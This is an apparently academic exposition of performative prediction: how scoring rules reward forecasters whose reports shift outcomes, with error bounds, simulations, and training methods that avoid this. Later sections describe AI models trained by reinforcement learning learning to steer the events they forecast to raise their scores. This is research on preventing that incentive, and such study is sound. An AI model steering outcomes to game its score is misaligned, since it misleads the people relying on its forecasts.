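A small distance between two models also doesn't guarantee a similar loss. Miller and colleagues point out that L_z is often so large that the limit excludes nothing. In their example where the stable model has the highest loss, L_z grows with the range of allowed parameters. Once the response is strong enough to produce this result, the limit exceeds the distance from the stable model to the edge of that range. Widening the range can make the difference in loss between the stable and optimal models arbitrarily large.

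Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues could shrink their bound by regularising the loss. Adding a penalty that depends only on the report increases the curvature γ without changing the stake, whereas multiplying the score by a constant changes both. But with the penalty, the stable report is no longer accurate.

Suppose the principal subtracts 9(p − 0.5)² from the quadratic score, the accurate forecast is 0.7, and the slope of f is 0.2. The best-scoring report is then 0.5167, almost the same as the stable report of 0.5163. But the event's probability after either report is about 0.663. The rule is also no longer proper, because the subtracted term always pulls the best report towards 0.5. Even for an event that the forecaster can't influence, a belief of 0.7 would lead to a report of 0.52. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants a low loss, but not to a principal who wants to know the probability.

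### How large the errors are in simulations

An upper limit doesn't show how large the error usually is. Oesterheld and colleagues computed the error for the quadratic rule in two simple settings. With two outcomes, they took f to be a straight line and found the best-scoring report for slopes from 0 to 1 and accurate forecasts across all possible probabilities. When measuring that report's distance from the accurate forecast, they stopped at a slope of 0.95, because the results become unstable as f approaches the line on which every report is accurate.

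The table gives the largest errors for each slope, which also follow from Chan's formula for the best quadratic report, along with the limits.

| Slope of f | Largest inaccuracy | Limit from Theorem 3 | Largest distance from p* | Limit from Theorem 4 | Earlier limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
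| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.8 |

Up to a slope of 0.5, both theorems give exactly the largest error that occurs. The worst case occurs when the accurate forecast is just high enough to make 1 the best report. With a slope of 0.2, that forecast is 0.875, and a report of 1 leads to a probability of 0.9. Above a slope of 0.5, the largest inaccuracy starts to fall while the limit keeps rising. Oesterheld and colleagues found that their limits for the logarithmic rule are also exact up to a slope of 0.5.

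A slope of 0.5 is also where the quadratic score stops having a single peak, and Miller and colleagues prove a general version of that threshold. Under a condition that any straight-line f meets, the loss including the effect of the prediction has curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, where β is again how much the gradient of the loss changes with the data. For the quadratic rule, γ and β are both 2, so the lower bound is 2 − 4L, which reaches zero at L = 0.5.

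Typical errors are about half the largest ones. If the accurate forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the mean inaccuracy is α/4 for slopes α up to 0.5 and (1 − α)/4 for steeper slopes. The mean is five percentage points at a slope of 0.2, and a little over six when averaged over all slopes from 0 to 1.

For the second setting, Oesterheld and colleagues used five outcomes and 1,000 random influence functions of the form f(p) = Ap, where A is a five-by-five matrix. Each column lists the probabilities that would follow if the forecaster declared one particular outcome certain. For any other report, the resulting probabilities are the average of the columns weighted by the reported probabilities. They drew each column uniformly from all probability distributions over the five outcomes. They abandoned 52 runs that did not finish within 120 seconds, leaving 948.

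| Straight-line distance | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From report to resulting probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From report to accurate forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These distances combine the errors in all five probabilities. Wrongly moving 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.10, so the mean inaccuracy is about as serious as a seven-point error in a two-outcome forecast. A quarter of the reports were off by the equivalent of nearly ten points or more. The inaccuracy and the distance from the accurate forecast had a correlation of 0.958, so nearly accurate reports that were far from the accurate forecast, like the one 0.8 away, must have been rare.

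The limits were much looser than with two outcomes. Under the quadratic rule with five outcomes, Theorem 3 limits the inaccuracy to at most about 0.894L, which exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.404 on average. Most of the excess arose because the limit must cover a report that declares one outcome certain, where the stake is largest. When Oesterheld and colleagues used the stake at the actual report instead, the average excess fell to 0.064. A principal can calculate this tighter limit only after receiving the report.

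Inaccuracy correlated somewhat more strongly with the accurate forecast's distance from equal chances for all five outcomes (0.411) than with the strength of influence, L (0.312). This fits the theory, since the stake is zero at equal chances and grows with distance from them.

These averages depend heavily on how the researchers drew f. The mean inaccuracy and the mean excess together imply that L averaged about 0.56, so in the most responsive direction the outcome moved by more than half as much as the forecast. That may be realistic for a prominent forecast of a bank run, but most forecasts surely have less influence and would have smaller errors. Random tables also don't represent any particular audience. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the results as an initial estimate from a toy model and call for more specific models of f.

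Straight lines also leave out many plausible reactions, such as the reversion that Chan modelled. They leave out sudden responses as well, and the theorems do little to limit the error in those cases. In the earlier example, an event has a probability of 0.4 unless a forecast of 0.45 or more leads the authorities to prevent it. The best quadratic report is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.45, and Theorem 3 doesn't apply because f jumps there. If the probability instead fell smoothly to 0 between forecasts of 0.44 and 0.45, the theorem would apply, but L would be at least 40 and the limit on the error, L/2, would be at least 20.

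## Choosing a rule with a smaller error

By Theorem 3, the inaccuracy of a best-scoring report is at most L times |g|/g′, the ratio of stake to curvature. The principal usually cannot change L, which measures how strongly people react to a forecast, but she chooses the rule and therefore the ratio. For an event with two outcomes, she can make the ratio as small as she likes, though some forecasts will then carry vastly larger payments than others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

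### An exponential rule for two outcomes

Suppose the principal wants |g|/g′ to equal 1/K at every report, for some number K that she picks. The stake must then grow at the constant rate K as the report rises, as a debt does under compound interest. An exponential curve does this:

G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, g(p) = e^(Kp), g′(p) = Ke^(Kp).

In Theorem 5, Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any L and any ε above zero, some strictly proper rule keeps every best-scoring report on a two-outcome event within ε of the resulting probability. Their proof uses a rule that scores a report of p as e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it does not. The expected score for an honest report, e^(Kp)/K, is strictly convex in p, so the rule is strictly proper. Theorem 3 limits the inaccuracy to L/K, which equals ε when K = L/ε.

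For the straight-line distance they use, the same argument requires K = √2·L/ε. Their supplement gives half this value, which guarantees only an error bound of 2ε, but the theorem still holds because K can be any size.

In the example where 0.7 is the accurate forecast and the slope of f is 0.2, a principal who wants an error of at most 0.01 sets K = 20. The best-scoring report then satisfies p − f(p) = 0.2/20, or 0.8(p − 0.7) = 0.01. The forecaster therefore reports 0.7125, and the event's probability becomes 0.7025. The error is 0.01, compared with 0.053 under the quadratic rule and 0.041 under the logarithmic rule.

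If people react more strongly than she assumed, the error grows in proportion. Throughout the table, K is 20 and the accurate forecast is 0.7.

| Slope of f | Exponential rule: best report | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy | Quadratic rule: resulting probability | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.010 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
| 0.4 | 0.733 | 0.713 | 0.020 | 0.820 | 0.180 |
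| 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.030 | 0.880 | 0.120 |
| 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0.940 | 0.060 |

The exponential rule also avoids the sudden change at a slope of 0.5, where the quadratic rule starts to reward only reports of 0 or 1. For any straight-line f with a slope between 0 and 1, the score has a single peak, at a distance of α/(K(1 − α)) above the accurate forecast, where α is the slope. (If that point is above 1, the forecaster reports 1.)

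At a slope of 0.8, however, the forecaster still raises the event's probability from 0.7 to 0.86. When L is below 1, Theorem 5 also bounds the report's distance from the accurate forecast, but this requires a larger K, equal to L/((1 − L)ε). To keep the report within 0.05 of the accurate forecast, the principal needs K = 5 if L is 0.2 and K = 80 if L is 0.8.

### Which accurate forecast the rule favours

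Under the exponential rule the stake is always positive, so the forecaster gains if the event becomes more likely. This matters when several forecasts are accurate. For the bank run, L is about 1.25, and K = 25 keeps the inaccuracy within 0.05. The best report is then about 0.944, which leads to a run with probability 0.925, so the newspaper gets a nearly accurate forecast but the bank very probably fails.

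If the principal instead uses the mirror image of the rule, with g(p) = −e^(−Kp), the forecaster gains when the event becomes less likely. With K = 25, the forecaster's best report is 0.08, and the probability of a run is about 0.093.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a preference of this kind is unavoidable. Because G is strictly convex, the accurate forecast that scores best is always the highest or the lowest one under any strictly proper rule. They consider this undesirable because the forecaster still has a strong incentive besides honesty, even if the two are compatible. A principal who knows which outcome she prefers can at least choose whether the rule favors the highest or the lowest accurate forecast, and for the bank run that choice seems far more important than the last few percentage points of accuracy.

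### What the smaller error costs

The exponential rule's drawback is that its penalty for the same mistake varies greatly with the probability. The table shows the scores for K = 10, which guarantees an error of at most 0.05 when L is 0.5. The last column gives the expected loss from reporting a probability 0.01 too high for an event the forecaster cannot influence.

| True probability, reported honestly | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Loss from reporting 0.01 too much |
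|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.4 | −1.8 | 0.0065 |
| 0.50 | 89.0 | −59.4 | 0.079 |
| 0.75 | 632.8 | −1,175.2 | 0.97 |

For a misreport of the same size, the loss at 0.75 is 148 times the loss at 0.25. In general, this ratio is e^(K/2). A forecaster loses about 0.87 by reporting 0 when the true probability is 0.25, but 0.97 by reporting 0.76 when it is 0.75.

Reducing the permitted error makes this much worse. If the principal wants to keep the error within 0.01 instead of 0.05, K rises from 10 to 50 and the ratio rises from 148 to about 7 × 10¹⁰.

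Part of this unevenness comes from using a curve that rises all the way from 0 to 1. The symmetric curve G(p) = cosh(K(p − 0.5))/K is lowest at 0.5 and rises exponentially on both sides. (Here cosh x is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ.) For this curve, |g|/g′ is always below 1/K, so it gives the same guarantee. Its penalties are equal at 0.25 and 0.75 and smallest at 0.5.

| Guaranteed error, if L = 0.5 | K | Exponential rule: penalty at 0.75 relative to 0.25 | Symmetric rule: penalty at 0.75 relative to 0.5 |
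|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 148 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 130,000 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |

The symmetric rule looks usable for a guarantee of 0.05 but seems impractical for 0.01. The logarithmic rule, whose penalties differ by only a third between 0.5 and 0.75, gives a guarantee of about 0.11 for the same L.

### Why every such rule has uneven stakes

Theorem 6 establishes that no cleverer curve avoids exponential growth. Suppose a rule keeps the error below ε for every f with Lipschitz constant L, and consider true probabilities in a range from a to b, where a is at least 3ε and b at most 1 − 4ε. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the expected loss from overstating the probability by 4ε/(L + 1) at different points in this range. The largest loss is at least

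L/(2L + 6) × [3(L + 1)/(L + 3)]^m, where m = (L + 1)(b − a)/(8ε) − 5/2,

times the smallest. For a fixed L, this grows exponentially in 1/ε.

The proof uses events that become less likely as the forecast rises. Let f be a straight line with slope −L near p*, its only accurate forecast. A report that differs from p* by d then has an error of (1 + L)d, so a rule that guarantees an error below ε must keep the best report within δ = ε/(1 + L) of p*.

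Suppose the forecaster has a positive stake in the event. If the forecaster lowered its report by 2δ, the event would become more likely by 2Lδ, and the forecaster would gain in proportion to its stake. Only the penalty for the misreport can deter it, and that penalty depends on how much the stake changes between the two reports. Oesterheld and colleagues calculate that the stake must grow by a fraction of at least 2L/(L + 3) between the lower report and the best one.

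The same argument applies to an accurate forecast almost anywhere in the range. For L = 0.5, the required growth of 29 per cent must occur at least once in every stretch of length 4δ, or about 2.7ε. Halving ε fits twice as many of these stretches into the range, so the growth compounds twice as often. Where the stake is negative, the mirror image of the argument applies. The stake may change sign in the middle of the range, so the proof counts only half of the range. This possible change of sign is also why the symmetric rule can do so much better than the exponential one.

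The formula gives weak limits for the errors a principal is likely to care about. With L = 0.5 and probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, its value is below 1 at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, so it rules out no rules at those errors. The value is about 4 at ε = 0.005 and about 5,000 at ε = 0.002. The figures of 148 and 7 × 10¹⁰ therefore apply to the exponential rule and are not minimums for all rules.

The minimum is probably much closer to the symmetric rule's figures than to the formula's. For a smooth rule, Theorem 3 is exact at reports strictly between 0 and 1. If the ratio |g|/g′ exceeds ε/L at some report, the guarantee can hold only if that report is never the best one for any f whose slope there is L or −L. A rule that keeps the ratio below ε/L everywhere needs a stake that grows at least as fast as an exponential with K = L/ε.

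### Paying people and training models

Oesterheld and colleagues consider it unrealistic to offer a human expert millions of dollars for forecasts near 2/3 and only a few cents for forecasts near 1/2. The exponential rule produces differences this large when L is 0.5 and the permitted error is half a percentage point. K is then 100, and a misreport that costs the expert six cents near 1/2 costs about a million dollars near 2/3.

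Even with K = 10, an expert who reports 0.75 loses 1,175 if the event does not happen, and one who reports 1 loses about 19,800. The principal can add 19,800 to every payment so that she never has to collect money from the expert, since a fixed sum does not affect the report. But an expert who believes the probability is 0.25 would then receive a nearly fixed fee. Reporting 0.26 instead of 0.25 would lower the expected payment by less than a hundredth of a unit, so the expert would have almost no reason to put effort into careful work.

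A rule that penalizes errors unevenly also trains a model unevenly. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained with an exponential rule may be much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2 than near 2/3. Each training example changes the model's report in proportion to the curvature, Ke^(Kp), so examples with high reports dominate. With K = 50, an example at 0.75 has 7 × 10¹⁰ times the weight of a similar one at 0.25. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the smaller contribution is lost when a computer adds the two.

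A principal who has a rough idea of the answer can reduce the problem by paying more per point on questions where she expects a low probability. This leaves the best report unchanged. If she is confident that the report will be between 0.15 and 0.35, the penalties within that range differ by a factor of 7.4 when K is 10, but by a factor of 22,000 when K is 50.

### A race with three candidates

With three outcomes, the forecaster has another way to influence the event. Suppose candidate A leads B and C, who compete for the same voters. Any published gap between B's and C's chances sets their supporters against each other and helps A. A's probability of winning is 0.5 plus a fifth of the reported gap, and B and C split the remaining probability equally. The only accurate forecast is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and L is about 0.35.

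| Rule | Best-scoring report for A, B and C | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.523, 0.295, 0.182 | 0.523, 0.239, 0.239 |
| Logarithmic | 0.509, 0.281, 0.210 | 0.514, 0.243, 0.243 |
| Exponential for each candidate, K = 20 | 0.58, 0.42, 0 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |

Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster is exactly right about A, but it reports a false lead for B over C because doing so makes A more likely to win, and it benefits from A winning. Reporting a false lead for C would work equally well.

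The last row shows what happens if the principal scores each candidate's probability with the exponential rule and adds up the three scores. For an event with two outcomes and the same L, K = 20 would keep the error within 0.02. With three candidates, the forecaster reports that B has a 42 per cent chance and C has none, when each has 21 per cent. This report scores more than four times as much as the accurate one. The rule penalises a mistake about A roughly 150 times as heavily as the same mistake about B or C, because A's probability is higher. The forecaster therefore gives up accuracy about B and C to make A more likely to win.

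Increasing the penalty for misreporting the gap between B and C would help with this f. But the principal would have to make the honest-score curve bend more sharply in that direction, which would make it steep as soon as B and C are no longer level. In a race where B is ahead of C, the forecaster would then have a large stake in B beating C, and a different f could let it help B do so by misreporting A.

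### The proof for three outcomes

Theorem 7 states that for any L above zero, there is an error that no proper rule for three outcomes can exclude. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any rule the principal chooses, an f like the one in the election.

With three outcomes, the possible reports form a triangle with one corner for each outcome, and G can be pictured as the height of a surface above it. Because G is strictly convex, the surface is shaped like a bowl. A contour is a curve along which G is constant, so accurate forecasts at any two points on it would earn the same expected score. The region inside a contour, where G is lower, is convex.

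Oesterheld and colleagues begin the proof by finding a nearly straight stretch of contour. They draw a circle around the centre of the triangle, half as wide as the largest circle that fits inside it, and take the point u on the circle where G is highest. The contour through u encloses the circle and touches it at u, so near u it turns by an angle of at most 2l/r over a short length l, where r is the circle's radius. At u, uphill is directly away from the centre, and sideways is at right angles to that. They follow the contour from u to a nearby point v and call the sideways distance between the two points 2ε.

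Next they choose f. For L up to 2, its accurate forecast, p*, lies a distance Lε downhill of u. For larger L, they use the same f as for L = 2. The outcome probabilities depend only on how far the report is to the side of p*. A report a distance s to the side moves them uphill from p* by Ls, up to 2Lε. In the election, uphill is towards A, and the sideways distance is proportional to the reported gap between B and C.

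Any report with an inaccuracy of at most ε lies within ε of the uphill line through p* and u, because the resulting probabilities always lie on that line. The report therefore moves the probabilities uphill by at most Lε, which takes them no further than u. Under a proper rule, no report can score more than the honest score at the resulting probabilities, so this one scores at most G(u).

The report v is 2ε to the side. It moves the probabilities uphill by 2Lε, past u and beyond the contour. Its expected score is the height, at those probabilities, of the plane that touches the bowl at v. The plane's height at v is G(v), which equals G(u) because u and v are on the same contour. From v, the plane rises in nearly the same direction as the bowl does at u, because the contour has hardly turned between them. The probabilities are at least Lε uphill of v. If the stretch of contour is short enough,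 the gain from this is at least twice any loss from their being 2ε to the side. So v scores more than G(u) and beats every report with an inaccuracy of ε or less, even though its own inaccuracy is at least 2ε.

### Why two outcomes are different

For an event with two outcomes, the possible reports form a line instead of a triangle. A contour of G is then at most two points, one on each side of G's minimum, so the report can't move along a contour. To move the event's probability toward higher G, a forecaster has to move its report along the same line. The curvature and the stake therefore both depend on how quickly G rises along that line. The principal can make the curvature as large as she likes relative to the stake by choosing an exponential G, whose second derivative can be any factor K times its first.

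In a triangle she does not have this freedom. Along a contour, the sideways curvature of a smooth G equals G's steepness divided by the radius of the contour's bend, so making G steeper increases the stake and the sideways curvature by the same factor. The ratio of stake to curvature is at least the radius of the bend, and she could make it small everywhere only if every contour bent sharply everywhere. But for any circle inside the triangle, the contour through the point on the circle where G is highest encloses the circle, so it bends no more sharply there than the circle does. The largest circle that fits has a radius of about 0.41. For any smooth rule with three outcomes, a limit from Theorem 3 that holds for every report is therefore at least about 0.41L.

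The logarithmic rule's limit was less than half of the quadratic rule's with two outcomes, but Theorem 3 gives it no finite limit with three. If one outcome is almost impossible and the other two are about equally likely, the forecaster loses a very large amount if the unlikely outcome happens, but the curvature between the other two stays close to 2. The forecaster then loses little by misreporting the probabilities of those two, compared with the possible gain from making the unlikely outcome even less likely.

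### How large the unavoidable error is

For small L, the f in the proof forces an inaccuracy of at least √6/192 × L, or about 0.013L, in straight-line distance. The quadratic rule guarantees an inaccuracy of at most √(2/3) × L, or about 0.82L, which is 64 times as much. The best possible guarantee for three outcomes lies between these two figures.

| L | Error that no rule can exclude | Quadratic rule's limit |
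|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.082 |
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.163 |

Wrongly moving 0.0018 of probability from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.0025. So when L is 0.2, Theorem 7 rules out only guarantees tighter than about a fifth of a percentage point, and few principals would need a guarantee that tight. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that the method for two outcomes cannot work for three. It does not prove that large errors are unavoidable.

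The quadratic rule's limit on error is as low as it can be, at least for L up to 0.5, because some forecasts reach it. Suppose the accurate forecast is (0.833, 0.083, 0.083) and the probabilities move a fifth of the way from it towards the report. The report with the highest expected quadratic score gives the first outcome a probability of 1, but the outcome's actual probability is then 0.867. Across all three outcomes, the distance between the reported and actual probabilities is 0.163, which is the limit for L = 0.2. A principal who wants a better guarantee for three outcomes would need a different rule.

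Oesterheld and colleagues expect that some of their bounds could be improved, but later work has mostly taken other directions. Schitter and Abriola, in *Mercados de predicción y predicciones performativas*, use the same ratio of stake to curvature to bound traders' errors in a prediction market on events with two outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* replaces the single forecaster with several competing ones.

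*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) presents a broader impossibility theorem that also covers conditional forecasts. It applies to ordinary scoring rules under which some outcomes are easier to forecast than others. In one example, an event has a probability of 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under the other. Correct forecasts lead to the first action and score −0.25 on average under a version of the quadratic rule. Reporting 0.4 for both leads to the second action and scores higher, at −0.21, even though the forecast for that action is off by 0.15. The theorem shows that such rules sometimes fail to reward accuracy, but not how large the error must be, so the gap between 0.013L and 0.82L appears to remain open.

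## Holding the outcome fixed while the report is chosen

So far, the forecaster has compared reports by S(p, f(p)), which includes each report's effect on the outcome. A principal who trains the forecaster, or designs how it reasons, can change this comparison while keeping the scoring rule. If the forecaster instead compares reports by S(p, q), with q held fixed, any strictly proper rule makes q the best report. The difficulty is ensuring that the outcome still has probability q once q is reported.

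### Why stable reports are accurate

A report p* is stable if it scores best when the outcome's probability is held fixed at f(p*), the probability that p* produces. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the accurate ones. With the probability fixed at f(p*), only the report f(p*) scores best, so p* is stable exactly when p* = f(p*).

The proof makes no assumption about the number of outcomes, the strength of the influence or the curvature of the rule. A principal who can obtain a stable report therefore doesn't need exponential payments. In the race where a false gap between B and C helped candidate A, the only stable report is the accurate one, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). A free share in the event changes the best-scoring report but not the stable one.

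When several forecasts are accurate, stability does not determine which one is reported. In the bank run, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all stable. Oesterheld and colleagues see this lack of preference as an advantage over a forecaster that picks whichever accurate forecast makes the outcome easiest to predict. In most of the procedures below, the starting point determines which stable forecast the newspaper publishes.

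### A game between the report and the belief

The same idea can be described as a game in which two players choose at the same time. One chooses the report p and receives S(p, q), so it does best by reporting p = q. The other chooses the belief q and receives S(q, f(p)), so it does best by believing f(p), the probability that the report leads to. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, exactly when p = q = f(p). The report is therefore accurate in every equilibrium.

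In the example where 0.7 is accurate and f has a slope of 0.2, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 0.7. If only the first player moved to 0.767, the belief would stay at 0.7 and that player's expected quadratic score would fall from 0.790 to 0.786.

The result changes if the report comes first. The second player then responds with q = f(p). The first player anticipates this and reports p = 0.767, which maximises S(p, f(p)). Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described this leader-and-follower version in 2020.

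The two players could be parts of one AI system, one that models the world and one that writes forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical data might produce such a system. A model's predictions can't change past events, so training never rewards the model for steering events, and it may learn only to match its reports to its beliefs. If someone then asks it about an event that its answer will affect, its beliefs change with each answer it considers, and it can settle only on an accurate one.

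This is a conjecture about what the model learns. A model that maximises its expected score, partly by influencing the outcome, would give the same answers on historical data as a model that treats the outcome as fixed, because their reports differ only when the report can affect the outcome. The principal therefore can't tell from good performance on such data which kind of model she has.

### Repeated best response

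The simplest way to look for a stable report is to repeatedly replace the report with the best response to the probability it produces. Under a strictly proper rule, that response is f(p), so this is the same repeated correction that finds the accurate forecast when L is below 1. In the 0.7 example, a first report of 0.2 leads to 0.6, then 0.68, then 0.696. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call the general version of this procedure repeated risk minimisation.

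When L is larger, the procedure still converges to an accurate forecast if it starts close enough to that forecast and the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. In the bank run, this condition on the slope holds at 0.1 and 0.9, but reports that start near the accurate forecast of 0.6 move away from it. A newspaper whose system always started from 0.5 would publish 0.1, and the bank would probably survive. If the system started from 0.65, the newspaper would publish 0.9. What happened to the depositors would therefore depend on the software's starting point, even though nobody would have chosen either result to improve the score.

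In the three-candidate race, two rounds are enough to settle from any starting report. The first response gives B and C equal chances, and when the next report does the same, the response is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

### Small steps instead of full ones

Machine learning systems usually improve by small adjustments in the direction that raises the score. The full rate at which the expected score changes with the report, derived earlier, is g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p). If the forecaster treats the outcome probability as a constant while it differentiates, the second term disappears, and each step is

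new report = p + ηg′(p)(f(p) − p),

where η is a small positive number, the step size. Programmers call the instruction to treat a quantity as constant a stop-gradient.

Under the quadratic rule, the two terms in the 0.7 example are as follows.

| Report | Accuracy term, g′(p)(f(p) − p) | Influence term, f′(p)g(p) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
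| 0.767 | −0.107 | 0.107 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.160 | 0.120 | −0.040 |

A forecaster that follows the accuracy term alone stops at 0.7, and one that follows the sum stops at 0.767. For the first forecaster, the choice of rule affects how fast the report moves but not where it can stop, because g′ is positive.

Treutlein and Hudson prove that for an event with two outcomes, small enough steps converge from a nearby start whenever f has a slope below 1 at the accurate forecast and g′ is positive there. This includes cases where repeated best response does not converge, such as f(p) = 1 − p. In that case, steps using the quadratic score with η = 0.1 move the forecast from 0.2 to 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435, and on towards 0.5. In the bank run example, small steps still move the forecast away from 0.6, because the slope of f there is above 1.

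Small steps can also prevent cycles in races with more candidates. In the earlier race where publishing (a, b, c) makes the actual probabilities (c, a, b), a forecaster who starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and responds fully each time keeps repeating the same three forecasts. If the forecaster moves only halfway each time, the forecast goes to (0.35, 0.45, 0.2), then (0.275, 0.4, 0.325), then (0.3, 0.338, 0.363), and approaches one third for each candidate.

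The general guarantee for three or more outcomes has a stricter condition. Oesterheld and colleagues require the strength of influence at the accurate forecast to be less than the rule's smallest curvature there divided by its largest. This ratio is 1 for the quadratic rule but about 0.34 for the logarithmic rule at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The steps may still converge when influence is stronger than the theorem allows.

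### Training on observed outcomes

A forecaster that knows f can do all this before it publishes anything. If a developer doesn't know f, they can have the model publish a report, wait for the outcome, and use the score to adjust the model.

Let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a given y, the score changes with the report p at the rate g′(p)(y − p), or 2(y − p) under the quadratic rule. When the program computes this rate, y is already fixed, so the calculation leaves out any effect the report had on y. Averaged over outcomes, the rate is g′(p)(f(p) − p), which is the accuracy term alone.

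With a step size of 0.01 and a report of 0.7, the report rises by 0.006 if the event happens and falls by 0.014 if it doesn't. These changes average to zero when the event's probability is 0.7. At a report of 0.767, the event has a probability of 0.713, so the average step is about −0.001 and the report drifts back down. Individual outcomes keep moving the report, so it settles only if the step size shrinks over time.

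Training methods that compare the total scores of different reports reintroduce the influence term. Policy gradients, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, have the model try varied reports and make those that scored well more likely. In the 0.7 example, a report of 0.8 scores slightly higher on average than the accurate report of 0.7, so this kind of training moves the report above 0.7 and ends at 0.767. The same happens if the model learns to estimate the average score for each report and then picks the report with the highest estimate. Some newer algorithms for performative prediction estimate the influence term on purpose, because their designers want a low loss.

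The choice of training method therefore matters a lot, even though both methods use the same scores from the same rule. Developers first train language models using the gradient of a score on known text, which is the safer method here. They then often use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for steering the outcomes it is scored on if its reports affect them.

How quickly a model would learn to steer the outcome depends on how much steering improves its score. If it tried the reports 0.7 and 0.767 repeatedly, it would need around 50,000 trials of each for their average scores to differ by two standard errors. In the bank run, it would need only about 340 trials each of the report of 1 and the accurate report of 0.9. A model may therefore take a long time to exploit weak influence, though one that can reason about f doesn't need to learn from trials.

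Oesterheld and colleagues point to a way to use reinforcement learning without the influence term, based on a method called decoupled approval. The model draws two reports independently, and the developer publishes one and scores the other against the outcome. Since the scored report did not cause the outcome, the model isn't rewarded for steering it. This would help where the score can't be differentiated, for example when the model can choose only from a short list of answers.

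Stuart Armstrong's 2018 "backwards-facing oracle" is instead trained so that each new report scores well on average against all past outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson show that if f is continuous and the reports converge to a value p* strictly between 0 and 1, then p* is accurate. Once the reports are close to p*, new outcomes occur with a frequency near f(p*), and in time they outweigh the earlier ones. The best report on the full record then approaches f(p*), so the reports can stay near p* only if f(p*) = p*.

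### Two meanings of regret

Online learning studies forecasters that make one prediction after another. Researchers usually judge a forecaster by its regret, the total score it missed by not following some better forecaster. Which forecasts lead to low regret depends on whether the better forecaster would have faced the same outcomes.

Oesterheld and colleagues measure regret against a comparison forecaster whose own reports don't change the outcomes. This forecaster sees each published report p, knows the probability f(p) that results from publishing it, and reports f(p). Under the quadratic rule, the average regret per round is then the average of (p − f(p))², apart from chance variation that fades over time.

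They prove that, for strictly proper rules in general, average regret tends to zero if and only if average inaccuracy does. The theorem assumes that f and the expected scores are continuous over the reports in use, and that the variance of the scores is bounded. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster can bound the variance by keeping its reports away from 0 and 1.

The reports don't have to converge. A forecaster that alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 for a series of identical banks would have no regret, since each forecast is accurate when it is made. If the reports do converge, vanishing regret means that they converge to an accurate forecast.

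In a 2022 paper, Jagadeesan and colleagues defined regret differently, by comparing the forecaster with one that would have published its own reports and faced the outcomes those reports produced. The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions in the 0.7 example.

| Report in every round | Average regret, same outcomes | Average regret, outcomes respond to the comparison forecaster |
|---|---|---|
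| 0.7 | 0 | 0.0027 |
| 0.767 | 0.0028 | 0 |

Under the second definition, an algorithm with "no regret" is guaranteed to learn to steer the outcome through its forecasts, so a developer needs to know which definition the algorithm's designers used.

Oesterheld and colleagues let the comparison forecaster know the probability of each event but not its outcome. If it also knew the outcomes, it would report 1 before every event that happened and 0 before every event that didn't, so its quadratic score would always be 1. Reducing regret would then be the same as raising one's own score, and the forecaster being scored would again have an incentive to steer the outcomes.

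### Many small traders

A prediction market can weaken the influence term without changing how traders reason. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues study, each trader reports a probability, and the market price is the average of these reports, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. The reports affect the event only through the price. Each trader still takes its own influence into account when maximizing its expected score under a strictly proper rule.

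A trader with weight w can move the price by only w times the change in its own report. In equilibrium, its error is therefore at most

w × |f′(price)| × |g(p)| / g′(p),

where p is its report. This is the earlier bound for a single forecaster, multiplied by the trader's weight. With two outcomes, Treutlein and Hudson show that the error equals this limit for any report strictly between 0 and 1.

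If all traders have the same weight in the 0.7 example and use the quadratic rule, the market's error shrinks quickly.

| Traders | Price | Resulting probability | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.706 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.701 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.7005 | 0.7001 | 0.0004 |

One large trader can make the price inaccurate. Suppose it holds half the capital and a great many tiny traders share the rest. The large trader reports 0.725, the tiny traders report 0.703, and the price is 0.714. The event's probability is 0.703, so anyone who wants the true probability might prefer the tiny traders' reports to the price. But if the public also responded to those reports instead of the price, the model would no longer apply.

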